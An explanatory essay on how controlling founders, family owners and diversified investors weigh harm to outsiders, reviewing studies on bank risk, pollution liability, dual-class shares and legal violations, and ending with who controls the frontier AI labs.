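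Diversified investors have a different reason to care. An index fund, which holds a small part of nearly every listed company, also loses money if a disaster at one company damages the others. Suppose an investor owns the same fraction of every company, and a fraction *h* of the outside harm falls on companies in the portfolio. In proportion to the investor's stake, the project is then worth:

85 − 140*h*

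The investor would oppose the project only if *h* were above 61%, but would want the safety measure if *h* were above about 7%. The table shows each decision as if the person making it owned the whole firm.

| | Starting the project | Buying the safety measure |
|---|---|---|
| Owner who counts the loss of the firm as 200 | +85 | −8 |
| Founder who counts the loss of the firm as 600 | +65 | +8 |
| Diversified investor, if other holdings bear 10% of the outside harm | +71 | +3 |
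| Society | −55 | +104 |

The founder and the diversified investor make the same choices here, but they would choose differently if the possible harm were 30,000 instead of 3,000. The project would then be worth −64 to the diversified investor but still +65 to the founder, who can lose no more than the firm. Fear of ruin is therefore a poor safeguard against very large harms, including the catastrophes that some people fear from AI. It also does not deter harm that never threatens the firm, such as pollution that nobody traces.

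An owner may also care about the victims. The safety measure costs the shareholders a net 8 and spares outsiders an expected loss of 112. A founder with 20% of the shares would bear only 1.6 of that cost, and so would want the measure if they valued each dollar of outsiders' losses at 1.5 cents or more. A sole owner would have to value it at about 7 cents. Because a controller with a small stake bears little of what the firm spends, they can waste its money or spend it on safety at little cost to themselves. Which they do depends on their character, and the other shareholders cannot correct a bad choice.

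### Whether diversified investors would step in

Condon (2020), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, argues that diversified investors should want to reduce the harm that one of their companies does to the rest, although scholars had traditionally expected such investors to take little interest in how any one firm behaves. In Condon's view, they may even direct a firm to earn less than it could, which contradicts US corporate law's basic assumption that all shareholders want the highest return from each company. That motive would explain why large institutional investors have pressed fossil-fuel producers to cut emissions.

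Tallarita (2023), in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, replies that index funds have little incentive or power to do this. They bear only a fraction of the social cost of climate change, so *h* in the example is small, because illness, damage to people's homes and losses to future generations mostly don't affect the value of a share portfolio. A single manager also advises dozens of index funds whose interests conflict. For example, a fund that holds only energy companies could lose from the same emissions cut that helps a fund holding the whole market. Finally, most companies, including most carbon emitters, are private or have a controlling shareholder, so index funds either own no shares in them or can't outvote the controller.

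For founder-led firms, the most serious objection is that index funds lack power, and there is some evidence for this. *Controlling Externalities* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2023) found that index funds raise environmental concerns mostly with firms in countries where ownership is dispersed, and that controlling shareholders are common among the largest energy and car companies. Index funds may be concentrating on firms where their votes count, although they may also just be more active in their home markets.

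Even investors with enough votes might not use them. Rose (2024), in *A Hard Look at Portfolio-Focused Stewardship*, doubts that pressing one company to protect the others they own would raise the portfolio's total value, given the practical obstacles. Rose also points out that diversified investors have other ways to deal with such harm.

Directors may consider the interests of diversified investors, but a Delaware court refused to make them run a company in those interests, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024). A company can adopt rules that oblige its managers to consider those interests. A controlling founder can usually block such rules, though, and could refuse to buy the safety measure in the example even if holders of 80% of the shares wanted it.

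### Banks with a large owner

Banks are the closest case that researchers have tested, because much of the loss from a bank failure falls on people other than its shareholders. Suppose a bank has 100 in loans, funded by 8 from shareholders and 92 from depositors. If the loans lose 30, the shareholders lose 8 and someone else loses 22. Deposit insurance moves that loss from depositors to the insurer, which removes depositors' reason to avoid risky banks.

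Laeven and Levine (2008), in *Bank Governance, Regulation, and Risk Taking*, studied almost 300 of the largest listed banks in 48 countries. They identified each bank's largest owner in 2001, counting only owners with at least 10% of the votes, and measured risk by how far the bank was from insolvency between 1996 and 2001:

*z* = (return on assets + capital as a share of assets) ÷ standard deviation of return on assets

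A *z* of 15 means that profits would have to fall 15 standard deviations below their average to wipe out the shareholders' money.

Banks were closer to insolvency when a large owner had more of the cash-flow rights. An increase of 28 percentage points in those rights (one standard deviation) went with a fall in *z* of about a third, from roughly 16 to 11 for a typical bank. The estimate halved and became statistically weaker when Laeven and Levine compared only banks in the same country, so differences between countries explained some of the original estimate. The wedge between the owner's votes and cash-flow rights made no clear difference.

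The effect of regulation on risk also depended on who owned the bank. The table gives the estimated change in risk when each kind of regulation increases by one standard deviation.

| Regulation | Widely held bank | Bank whose largest owner has 50% of the cash-flow rights |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter capital rules | Falls by 0.3 standard deviations | Rises by 0.2 |
| Tighter limits on business other than lending | No clear change | Rises by 0.4 |
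| Deposit insurance | No clear change | Rises by 0.4 |

Capital rules are supposed to make banks safer by requiring shareholders to put more of their own money at stake. Laeven and Levine suggest that the rules also make a bank less rewarding to own, and that owners who can direct the managers make up for this with riskier lending. On these figures, capital rules would stop reducing risk once the largest owner was entitled to about 30% of the cash flow. But the evidence on regulation is suggestive at best, since a country with fragile, family-owned banks may adopt strict rules because the banks are fragile.

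These results are consistent with the idea that owners with concentrated wealth are more cautious than diversified shareholders. The study compares banks that have a large owner with banks where hired managers face no strong shareholder. A manager with few shares gains little if a gamble succeeds and may lose their job if it fails, so an undiversified owner can be bolder than such a manager and still more cautious than a diversified investor.

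A bank's heavy borrowing also gives the owner less reason to be cautious. In the example of the failed loans, the owner would keep all of an unexpected profit but bear barely a quarter of the loss.

The size of an owner's stake is also a poor guide to how much of their wealth is in the bank, as Faccio and colleagues found for European firms. Laeven and Levine had no data on the owners' other assets, so they looked for signs of caution at banks where the founder's family still sat on a board, or where the owner's stake was especially large, and found none. This is some evidence against the theory of cautious owners, but it is weak evidence about founders themselves, because founders still managed only 3% of the banks.

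### Parent companies and toxic waste

Pollution is a better test than banking of what owners do when harm may come to light only years later, because regulators can see most of the risks a bank takes. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) used the US Supreme Court's 1998 ruling in *United States v. Bestfoods* to study what happens when a controlling shareholder becomes less liable for such harm.

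The case concerned who pays to clean up toxic sites when the subsidiary that polluted them can't. Courts in some regions had made the parent company pay if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely could have. The Supreme Court rejected that standard and ruled that a parent is liable only if it ran the polluting site itself or abused the legal separation between the companies, for example through fraud.

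About half of the plants in the study were in regions where the ruling gave parents new protection, and the rest were in regions where courts had already applied a narrow standard. Akey and Appel compared how emissions changed in the two groups from 1994 to 2003, allowing for differences between parents and between chemicals. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They defined a parent as a company that held at least half of a subsidiary's voting shares, so every parent was a controlling shareholder.

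Over the five years after the ruling, toxic emissions into the ground rose by about 5–9% at plants whose parents gained protection, relative to the others. Several further results suggest that the loss of liability caused the increase:

- Plants without a parent company showed no increase.
- Production and employment didn't change noticeably, but plants became about 15–17% less likely to improve their production processes to cut pollution.
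- The increase came from subsidiaries in weaker financial condition, where the parent was most likely to have faced a bill.
- Share prices rose by about 1% around the court hearing at parents with many affected plants.

Like the owners in the example who turned down the safety measure, these plants spent less on making an existing business safe; they did not expand a dangerous one. About 85% of the observations had no ground emissions, which can make percentage changes misleading, but the increase also appeared among plants that were already polluting.

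The rise was larger, about 17%, where the parent was publicly traded. It came mainly from firms whose executives would earn more if the share price became more volatile. Dispersed ownership of the parent evidently didn't prevent the harm, and the way boards paid hired executives may have made it worse. Akey and Appel caution that they could not weigh the harm against the benefits of limited liability.

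Owners can also choose a structure that limits their liability. Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes research in which each extra layer of companies between parent and plant was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. Companies may add layers to escape penalties, or they may put businesses that already polluted heavily into separate subsidiaries, so the figure does not measure how much pollution the layers cause.

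### Emissions at public and private firms

Akey and Appel studied a change in liability while the owner stayed the same. *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms* (Shive and Forster, 2019) compares different kinds of owner, using US greenhouse gas emissions data from 2007 to 2016. Greenhouse gases suit the question because almost all of their harm falls on people outside the firm.

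Independent private firms, meaning unlisted firms without a private-equity owner, emitted about 33% less than listed firms after allowing for industry, state, size, revenue and debt. Among the largest emitters, such as power stations, the gap was 72%. Independent private firms also faced fewer enforcement actions by the Environmental Protection Agency. Firms with a private-equity owner emitted about as much as listed ones.

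One explanation, which Shive and Forster take from a theory by Hart and Zingales, is that shareholders with a tiny stake in a company feel little responsibility for what it does. A few owners who know the decision is theirs may be more willing to give up profit. If so, founder control could reduce harm to outsiders.

The data give this explanation little support. Private-equity owners also have concentrated power, and their firms were no cleaner. Among listed firms, emissions were unrelated to whether the chief executive also chaired the board. The most common independent private firms in the energy industry were cooperatives. Their owners are their customers and often live near the power station, so they have reasons to limit pollution that a technology founder doesn't have. By contrast, research described in Smith School of Business's *Want a Greener Company?* found that environmental performance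 was up to 13% lower at family-controlled firms.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. Before adjustment, independent private firms emitted more per dollar of revenue than listed firms, so the result depends on the adjustments. Among electric utilities, where Shive and Forster could adjust for electricity output, the gap was only about a fifth, and it halved when they also adjusted for generator age.

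Their results for listed firms fit Condon's argument somewhat better. Firms with ten percentage points more mutual-fund ownership had about 10% lower emissions, though this may be because funds prefer to buy cleaner companies. The argument applies most strongly to index funds, which hold the whole market, but the link between index-fund ownership and emissions appeared only in a smaller sample with more controls.

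### The social costs of dual-class shares

None of these studies examines founders with high-vote shares. Shill (2023), in *The Social Costs (and Benefits) of Dual-Class Stock*, argues that decades of debate about such shares have overlooked harm to outsiders because scholars asked only whether the shares are good for investors. In 2023, Mark Zuckerberg had 61% of the votes at Meta with about 13% of the shares. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had 51% of the votes at Google's parent company with less than 12%. Shill worries that one or two people can direct a vast company's resources towards personal ends as well as business ones.

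He calls an act a "frolic" if it has little to do with the business plan that persuaded investors to give up their votes. A founder might give the company's money to their old school, or seek a religious exemption from a law that requires health insurance to cover contraception. The cost may be too small for shareholders to notice, but the act can still harm employees or the public.

In an "exploit", the founder uses secure control to build a very large company, then uses its size in ways that harm the public, for example by spending heavily on elections to defeat regulation. This serves the business plan and shareholders may profit from it, so giving them more votes would not stop it. Shill adds that US courts have given companies broad rights to political speech and some religious exemptions, and have not so far made those rights depend on how a company divides its votes.

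Exploits are the weaker part of Shill's case against dual-class shares. A widely held company also gains from defeating a costly regulation, just as dispersed shareholders gain from the harmful project in the worked example. Dual-class shares are responsible only if they helped the company grow so large or removed shareholders who would have objected. Shill relies mainly on growth, but many technology companies have become very large with one vote per share. And if Tallarita is right about index funds, few shareholders would have objected.

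Frolics depend more directly on the founder's control, but they need not be harmful. A founder who can spend the company's money on a personal cause can also spend it on safety that other shareholders would refuse to fund. Dual-class shares may therefore make harm to outsiders vary more between firms, just as powerful chief executives seem to make profits vary more.

Shill takes no position on whether the social costs outweigh the benefits. If secure founders develop more new medicines or software, much of the value goes to people who own no shares in the company. He doubts that anyone can measure the net effect, because of the selection problem. His main examples of harm are hypothetical companies, so they illustrate what a founder could do without showing how often founders do it.

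His proposed remedies differ accordingly. For frolics, he would make it easier for shareholders to put proposals to a vote, which would publicise the founder's conduct even if the founder can defeat every proposal. For exploits, he would have the government attach conditions to its contracts, but that gives it little influence over a company that sells mainly to the public.

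## Compliance with law and regulation

Laws against fraud, pollution and unsafe work discourage owners from profiting at other people's expense, and a founder who cares little about outsiders may still comply to avoid a fine. Researchers cannot easily tell whether controlled firms break the law less often than others, because they see only detected violations. Founding families and founder-CEOs have fairly good records on several measures, but family firms in particular may be harder to catch.

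### Recorded and actual violations

The proportion of firms with a recorded violation depends on how often firms offend and how often they get caught:

recorded rate = offending rate × chance of detection

Suppose family firms offend more often than other firms but are better at hiding it.

| | Offending rate | Chance of detection | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family firms | 10% | 30% | 3.0% |
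| Other firms | 8% | 40% | 3.2% |

The family firms have a slightly lower recorded rate of violations, although they break the law a quarter more often. In general, a group whose recorded rate is 20% lower than another's may break the law just as often but be 20% less likely to get caught.

How much this matters depends on the offence. An inspector can visit a factory whoever owns it, but false accounts may stay hidden until an employee or auditor reports them. Soltes argued in 2019 that firms discover most misconduct themselves and that regulators never punish it. Records of accounting fraud are therefore probably a worse guide to real behaviour than records of unsafe machinery.

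### Fewer lawsuits but more investigations

Founder-CEOs' record on violations that harm investors looks better or worse depending on who detects the violations. Bai, Khurana and Wang (2023), in *Patrolling the Securities Laws*, used freedom-of-information requests to obtain records of confidential investigations by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They matched these records to 2,882 firms in the S&P 1500 between 1997 and 2016 and compared founder-led firms with the rest, controlling for size, debt, share-price volatility and other characteristics.

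| Event in a given year | Average rate | Difference at founder-led firms |
|---|---|---|
| SEC investigation | 4.4% | +0.8 points |
| SEC letter querying the annual report | 27% | +2 points |
| SEC enforcement release on accounting | 1.4% | No clear difference |
| Lawsuit of any kind | 20% | −12 points |
| Shareholder lawsuit | About 13% | −11 points |

The finding that founder-led firms are 18% more likely to face an SEC investigation comes from the first row, since 0.8 is 18% of 4.4. The absolute difference is less than one extra investigation per hundred firms a year.

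The founder-led firms' accounts looked no worse than other firms'. Founder-led firms were about as likely to issue a restatement correcting past profits downwards, and their discretionary accruals were slightly smaller. Accruals are the part of reported profit that has not yet arrived as cash, such as a sale for which the customer still owes money. Researchers predict a normal level of accruals for each firm and treat any difference from that level, in either direction, as discretionary, because managers may have used it to flatter or smooth their results.

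Here SEC investigations rise while shareholder lawsuits fall, so at least one of these measures must reflect something other than how often founders break securities law. If founders broke the law more often, one would expect both to rise.

Bai and colleagues think that the SEC responds to the founders themselves. Its staff rely partly on tips and complaints and can investigate only some of the firms they hear about. Between 1992 and 2010, they closed about 45% of their initial inquiries without opening an investigation. They also miss serious cases, such as Bernard Madoff's vast investment fraud. They never fully investigated him, although the SEC's inspector general later concluded that they had ample grounds to do so.

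The extra investigations were concentrated among certain founders. A founder in the top quarter for overconfidence, as measured by unexercised share options, was 1.2 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than one in the bottom quarter. Investigations were also more common where the founder took a larger share of the top executives' pay, where the firm had more patents, and where more people searched for the founder's name on Google. A famous founder may attract more tips, and the SEC may fear looking negligent if it ignores them.

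This explanation implies that investigations of founder-led firms should end without an enforcement release more often. Founders ran the firm in 31% of firm-years in the sample, so the figures imply investigation rates of about 5.0% at founder-led firms and 4.2% at others. If enforcement releases were equally common in both groups, an investigation of a founder-led firm was about 16% less likely to lead to one. This would also suggest that founders offended less, since they had no more recorded violations despite closer scrutiny. But releases are rare, so finding no clear difference in them doesn't rule out a modest one. The accounting measures would also miss some offences that the SEC investigates, such as misleading public statements.

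The evidence that founders cause the extra investigations is weaker than the researchers suggest. One of their instruments is whether the chief executive had founded another company before, but serial founders may be bolder or better known than other executives, and the study links both traits to investigations. The researchers also examined founders who died or left because of illness, and report that investigations then fell by either 15 or 18 percentage points (their text gives both figures). The average rate is 4.4%, so the SEC must have been investigating these firms at more than three times the normal rate beforehand, unless investigations of the comparison firms rose sharply. A few unusual cases could produce this result.

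The sample's 31% share of founders is also oddly high. Fahlenbrach's large firms had a founder-CEO in about 11% of firm-years, and a broader sample of US listed firms, including many small ones, had about 12%. A looser definition of "founder" would explain the difference, but it would also make every comparison in the study less clear.

The difference in lawsuits looks too large to take literally, because it would remove most of the average firm's risk of a shareholder suit. The statistical evidence for it is also weak. The second essay in Nishikawa's dissertation independently supports its direction, finding that founder-led US firms were less likely to be sued. However, a suit requires shareholders who think they have lost money and lawyers who expect to win, and investors who admire a founder may be slower to sue. Earlier research by Banerjee and colleagues linked overconfident executives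 to more securities lawsuits, so overconfidence alone can't explain why the SEC pursues founders while shareholders are less likely to sue them.

Older studies of financial reporting were less favourable to founders. Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney found in 1996 that founder-CEOs were more likely to misstate profits, but they studied firms that had faced SEC enforcement. If the SEC scrutinises founders more closely, they will be overrepresented in such a sample. In 2005, Agrawal and Chadha found that firms were more likely to restate their profits when the chief executive belonged to the founding family. That category combines founders with their heirs, and the two groups have different records in the evidence on penalties.

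Studies of dual-class firms don't settle whether unequal voting rights make accounts less reliable. Hong and colleagues linked share-price crashes to large wedges between insiders' voting and cash-flow rights. Those crashes may mean that the firms had hidden bad news, but bad luck can also cause a crash at a firm that broke no accounting rules.

### Family firms that are harder to catch

Listed Japanese firms provide the most direct evidence that detection can distort the comparison. Dai (2026), in *The Dual-Edged Role of Family Control in Accounting Misconduct*, studied deliberate false accounting between 2015 and 2022. Dai counted a firm as a family firm if the founding family held at least 5% of its shares.

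In an ordinary statistical model, which treats every firm without a detected case as innocent, family firms were less likely to have committed misconduct. The estimate implies that a firm with a 3% chance of a recorded case would have about a 2.1% chance if it were a family firm.

Dai then used a model that estimates the chances of offending and of detection separately. Dai assumed that some events, such as a very poor share return that draws outside scrutiny, affect only detection, and that other factors, such as fast growth or a need for outside money, affect only the decision to offend. In this model, family firms offended *more* than other firms and were much less likely to get caught.

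The size of these effects is hard to believe. A non-family firm might have a 10% chance of offending and a 30% chance of being detected if it does. If offending and detection are otherwise unrelated, Dai's estimates imply that family ownership would change those chances as follows.

| | Non-family firm | Same firm under family ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of offending | 10% | 82% |
| Chance of detection | 30% | 0.8% |
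| Recorded rate | 3.0% | 0.7% |

Few people would believe that four in five such firms falsify their accounts. The model can produce extreme estimates because researchers observe only whether a firm both falsified its accounts and was caught, and must infer the chance of each. Its assumptions are also questionable, since a poor share return might tempt managers to falsify the accounts as well as draw attention to them. The model would not run with controls for industry, year or individual firm, so family firms may differ from the others for reasons it leaves out.

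The finding on detection is more plausible than the one on offending. Family firms with more relatives on the board were less likely to be detected than other family firms, but not clearly more likely to offend. The sample also leaves out any misconduct that began before 2015 or continued after 2022. If families hide misconduct for longer, the sample would miss more of their cases than of other firms' and make their behaviour look better than it was.

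Hidden offences could also explain a favourable result from China. *Excess control rights in family firms* examined 2,516 listed firms and found that voting rights in excess of ownership were associated with less financial misconduct in family firms than in others. The link depended on whether a family member chaired the board and how publicly visible the family was, which is consistent with the paper's theory that families use these votes to protect their reputation. But a family that chairs the board is also well placed to hide misconduct, and a visible family has more reason to do so.

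### Penalties for harming workers, customers and neighbours

Most offences in US enforcement records don't involve accounting. *Internal Governance Mechanisms and Corporate Misconduct* (Eugster, Kowalewski and Spiewanowski, 2022), a working paper that a journal published in revised form in 2024, uses a database of penalties maintained by the non-profit Good Jobs First. The database covers federal agencies, the Justice Department, state attorneys general and some state regulators. Safety, employment and environmental violations were the most common, and environmental penalties were the largest on average. According to Soltes, about 23% of US listed firms receive a sanction of some kind in a given year.

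In a study of 2,844 non-financial firms from 2007 to 2019, those with a founder-CEO paid roughly 31–36% less in total penalties than others, but did not have clearly fewer violations. Firms run by a founder's descendant paid roughly 62% more, again without a clear difference in the number of violations. These percentages are only a rough guide, because most firms pay nothing in most years, so the estimates mix the chance of a penalty with its size.

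Founders' good record also depends on holding their shareholdings constant. Penalties were larger where the chief executive, founder or not, owned more of the firm. In one of the paper's regressions, the combined effect on the logarithm of penalties is:

3.683 × chief executive's ownership share − 0.441 (if the chief executive is a founder)

A founder with about 12% of the shares would therefore have the same expected penalties as a hired executive with none.

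| Chief executive | Predicted penalties, compared with a non-founder who owns no shares |
|---|---|
| Non-founder with 2.1% of the shares | 8% higher |
| Founder with no shares | 36% lower |
| Founder with 11.1% | 3% lower |
| Founder with 20% | 34% higher |

Fahlenbrach found average stakes of 2.1% for hired executives and 11.1% for founders. At those stakes, founders' predicted penalties are only about 10% lower. A similar calculation using votes instead of shares puts the turning point at about 20%. Three-quarters of the chief executives in the sample held 1.8% or less, so the predictions for large holdings are based on few people. Those predictions still give little reason to expect a clean record from a founder with a dominant stake.

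The timing of penalties may also make founders look more compliant than they were, and descendants less compliant. Eugster and colleagues know when an authority punished a firm but not when the firm broke the law. They argue that offences come to light quickly. If some don't, a penalty for an offence committed under a founder may fall in the first years of a successor, who could be the founder's child.

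Firms had fewer violations and smaller penalties where large outside shareholders and institutional investors held more of the shares. This fits the idea that outside monitoring improves compliance, though such investors may simply avoid firms with bad records. Penalties were larger where directors held larger stakes, even when the directors were independent of management.

Dual-class firms also had fewer violations and smaller penalties in the paper's tables, although its text describes the relationship as negative in one place and positive in another. The researchers say their dual-class firms were ones in which a founder's descendants or their affiliates held at least 5% of the votes and sat on the board. The result therefore applies more to established families with extra votes than to founders who have just taken a company public.

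### Family firms, tax and toxic emissions

In 2010, Chen, Chen, Cheng and Shevlin compared family and non-family firms in the S&P 1500 between 1996 and 2000 and found that family firms avoided less tax, despite the founding families' power over them. They argue that tax schemes make a firm's finances harder to follow. Minority shareholders may suspect the family of using the complexity to take money for itself, and so pay less for the shares. A family with a large stake would lose more from the lower share price than it saved in tax.

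Less tax avoidance by family firms is good for public revenue, but it is only indirect evidence on compliance, because many tax schemes are legal. This restraint also depends on outside shareholders whose opinion affects the family's wealth. A family that owned the whole firm and never planned to sell would keep all the tax savings and have no minority shareholders to reassure.

Family control also seems to benefit a firm's neighbours in some cases. Berrone, Cruz, Gomez-Mejia and Larraza-Kintana compared toxic emissions at 194 US listed firms between 1998 and 2002, using the firms' legally required reports. Family-controlled firms polluted less, particularly when their operations were concentrated in one area. The difference did not depend on whether a family member was chief executive. A family that lives near its factories and employs local people has a local reputation to protect, which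 is part of its socioemotional wealth.

Firms report these emissions themselves, so the figures have some detection bias, but a factory's neighbours and regulators can check them more easily than they can check its accounts. The Smith School research mentioned earlier found worse environmental performance at family-controlled firms, so the advantage is not general. Local pressure may explain some of the disagreement, because a family whose plants are spread around the world has less local reputation to lose.

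The evidence on how owners treat employees is less favourable. The Belgian family firms described earlier paid and trained their staff less, though neither is illegal. In the US penalty data, safety violations, environmental violations and offences involving government contracts were more common and more costly where the chief executive also chaired the board. Consumer-protection violations were less common at such firms, and employment-law violations showed no clear difference. Founders often hold both posts, but the study gives no separate results for founders by type of offence.

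### Productive and destructive risk

A firm that spends heavily on an uncertain medicine is taking a productive risk, because success would create something of value, while one that skips safety inspections is taking a destructive risk, because it saves money only by exposing other people to harm or by breaking the law. Measures such as share-price volatility combine the two, so a study that finds more volatility at founder-led firms doesn't show whether the public should welcome or worry about it.

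The evidence doesn't fit well with the idea that each firm has a single appetite for risk, in which case firms that take more investment risk would also take more legal risk. Founder-CEOs spend more on research than their successors, yet their firms pay smaller penalties than others once their stakes are held constant. Family firms spend less on research than other firms and avoid less tax, which looks like general caution. But firms run by descendants pay larger penalties, and nothing in the research on family firms suggests that heirs are bolder investors than founders.

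Productive risk may still attract a regulator's attention. The link between patents and SEC investigations at founder-led firms could mean that the SEC treats ambitious research as a warning sign. It could also mean that inventive firms make more optimistic public claims, some of them misleading. The two kinds of risk can also overlap, as when a company launches a useful product before finishing the required safety tests. A founder who is sure the product is safe may see the tests as a pointless delay.

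### Reputation, control and weak boards

Families have more to lose from a scandal than a fine, because it can damage the family's name or cost it the firm. This should deter them from breaking the law, but it also gives them more reason to hide a violation. Let *q* be the chance of detection, *F* the fine, and *R* the owner's loss of reputation or control after a scandal. An owner who thinks only of these costs will break the law whenever:

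gain from offending > *q* × (*F* + *R*)

Suppose the gain is 10 and the fine is 20. An ordinary investor loses nothing beyond the fine, so *R* is 0, while a family would lose another 30.

| Chance of detection | Ordinary investor's expected cost | Family's expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8 | 20 |
| 10% | 2 | 5 |

At a 40% chance of detection, the investor would break the law but the family would not. Below 20%, both would, so a family that can control what outsiders learn has much less to fear from breaking the law.

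Once an offence has happened, the family also gains more than the investor from concealing it, even if an employee committed it without the family's knowledge. Cutting the chance of detection from 40% to 10% would save the investor an expected 6 and the family 15. Families might therefore prevent more offences and report fewer of those that still occur. Dai suggests that a family might quietly repay stolen money or correct the accounts without telling the auditors. That would undo some of the damage but leave other shareholders unaware of it.

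Fear of losing control works in a similar way. A founder whom shareholders can dismiss after a scandal has a strong reason to avoid one. If the founder holds most of the votes, that threat largely disappears, although a court or regulator may still be able to remove them. In the example, the controller would break the law at a 40% chance of detection if *R* fell below 5. The weaker threat of dismissal could help explain why penalties are larger where chief executives have more votes. The Chinese evidence points the other way, perhaps because families there use their votes to restrain managers or to hide more misconduct.

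Chen and Yin (2024), in *Corporate Misconduct and Subsequent Consequences in Family Firms*, describe the same tension as two conflicts. A large family owner can watch managers closely, which should reduce their misconduct. But the family's own interests may conflict with those of other shareholders, and there may be nobody inside the firm strong enough to stop the family.

Boards and employees usually check such an owner, but controlled firms can weaken both. A manager who reports a relative of the owner risks their career, and independent directors may have little influence if the family holds most of the other seats. In the US, a family can't easily stop people from reporting misconduct to the SEC, which pays rewards for original information that leads to penalties of more than $1 million. Concealment may therefore be harder at American family firms than Dai's Japanese results suggest.

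The audit committee, which oversees a firm's accounts, seems to matter more than the board as a whole. Eugster and colleagues found that firms had fewer violations and smaller penalties when more of the audit committee was independent, and fewer violations when it met more often. Agrawal and Chadha had found fewer restatements at firms whose boards or audit committees included an independent director with financial expertise. Yet firms with more independent directors overall had more violations, as did firms with a board committee on social responsibility. The most likely reason is that firms add directors and committees after authorities catch them, so a new committee may reflect past violations and is weak evidence that the firm now behaves better.

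### Founders of technology companies

The good record on tax and local pollution is mainly that of founding families, many of which have passed their firm to a later generation. Founder-CEOs have a good record on shareholder lawsuits and, after controlling for the size of their stakes, on the size of penalties. Penalties are larger when descendants run the firm or when the chief executive has a large holding.

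None of these studies reports separate results for first-generation technology founders. Technology firms make up about 15% of the firm-years in the US penalty data, and founders ran about 12% of all the firms. If founders were equally common in technology, the sample would contain about 270 firm-years of founder-led technology companies. The true number is probably higher, since founders are more common in young industries, but few of those founders would have held a majority of the votes.

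A software company can also have a clean record because it has few opportunities to commit the most common offences, such as those involving toxic waste or injured workers. Comparing firms within an industry removes part of this difference. But the offences that matter more for a software company, such as misuse of personal data or unfair treatment of competitors, take longer to investigate and depend on rules that may not yet cover a new product.

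Some of the reasons family owners show restraint are also weaker for these founders. They may not plan to hand the firm to their children, and their customers are spread around the world, so the opinion of one town matters less. But many are personally famous, and a scandal could make it harder to recruit engineers or raise money. Fame also seems to bring closer attention from the SEC, which should make their securities violations harder to hide. Fame is less of a safeguard where no agency has the staff or legal power to check the company's conduct.

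## Who controls the frontier AI labs

Founders hold a majority of the shareholder votes at five companies that train frontier AI models: SpaceX (which owns xAI), Anthropic, Meta, Alphabet (the parent of Google DeepMind) and the Chinese lab DeepSeek. But a trust with no financial stake elects most of Anthropic's board, and a nonprofit foundation appoints all of OpenAI's, so neither company fits the finance literature's usual categories. The table describes control in early December 2026 and gives dates for older figures.

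| Lab | Controller | Cash-flow rights | Voting rights | Who elects the board | Who can remove the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (SpaceX) | Elon Musk | About 42% | About 82% | Musk | Only Musk |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Co-founders about 9%, trust none | Co-founders roughly 57% of the general vote | Trust four seats, co-founders three | The board |
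| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | About 26% (October 2025) | Separate right to appoint directors | The foundation | The board |
| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Less than 12% (2023) | 51% (2023) | Page and Brin, if they agree | The board |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Less than 15% | More than 50% | Zuckerberg | The board he elects |
| Microsoft | Nobody | – | – | Shareholders in general | The board |
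| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | About 84% (2024) | Majority | Liang | Liang |

The chief executives of Alphabet and Microsoft are hired managers. Founders run the other five companies, but their control ranges from that of Musk, whom nobody else can dismiss, to that of Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has no voting control.

### xAI, controlled through SpaceX

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. Musk already controlled both companies, so the lab's controlling shareholder stayed the same, but the lab became part of a much larger rocket and satellite business, which went public in June. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class A shares carry one vote and Class B shares carry ten. Musk holds about 93% of Class B. He held 82.3% of the voting rights after the listing, assuming the underwriters bought all the extra shares available to them, and SpaceX's *Space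 Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) confirms that they did.

Estimates of Musk's cash-flow rights vary more. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) gives about 42%, while others give about 48%. Adjusting the filing's share counts for the extra shares explains the difference.

| Shares counted as Musk's | Percentage of SpaceX |
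|---|---|
| Shares that he and his trusts hold, excluding unvested ones | 40.1% |
| The same, plus 350 million shares he has options to buy | 41.9% |
| The same, plus 1.3 billion unvested performance shares | 47.5% |

Musk can already vote the performance shares, but he keeps them only if SpaceX meets certain targets and other conditions. They therefore count toward his voting rights but not yet his cash-flow rights, for which 42% is the better figure. Even 42% is slightly too high, because he has to pay to exercise his options. The wedge between his voting and cash-flow rights is about 40 percentage points. He would have nearly 80% of the votes without the performance shares, so his control doesn't depend on them.

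SpaceX's charter gives Musk further protection. Class B holders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which means five on a board of eight. Only Class B holders can remove him as a director, chairman or chief executive. SpaceX's board therefore can't dismiss him, whereas the board of an ordinary dual-class firm can dismiss a founder, even if the founder can then replace the board.

These rights last as long as any Class B shares exist. A Class B share normally becomes a one-vote share when its owner sells it, which acts as a very weak sunset clause based on ownership. Other people hold only about 384 million Class B shares. If they kept them, Musk could sell nearly all his shares and still have a majority of the class with about 3% of the company. He would lose his majority of the general vote, but he would still choose most of the directors, and nobody else could dismiss him.

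Pledging a Class B share as security for a loan also ends its extra votes, with some exceptions. This gives Musk a reason to avoid the kind of borrowing described earlier. According to the filing, he had pledged only 237,530 shares, all Class A.

Other shareholders can't easily challenge him in court either. To sue on the company's behalf, they must together hold 3% of the shares, a stake that would have cost more than $50 billion at the expected offering price of $135. Investment funds linked to Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director, hold nearly 4%, which is above that threshold. But his firm is hardly independent, because it leases computing equipment to xAI under contracts worth about $20 billion.

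### Anthropic's founders and its trust

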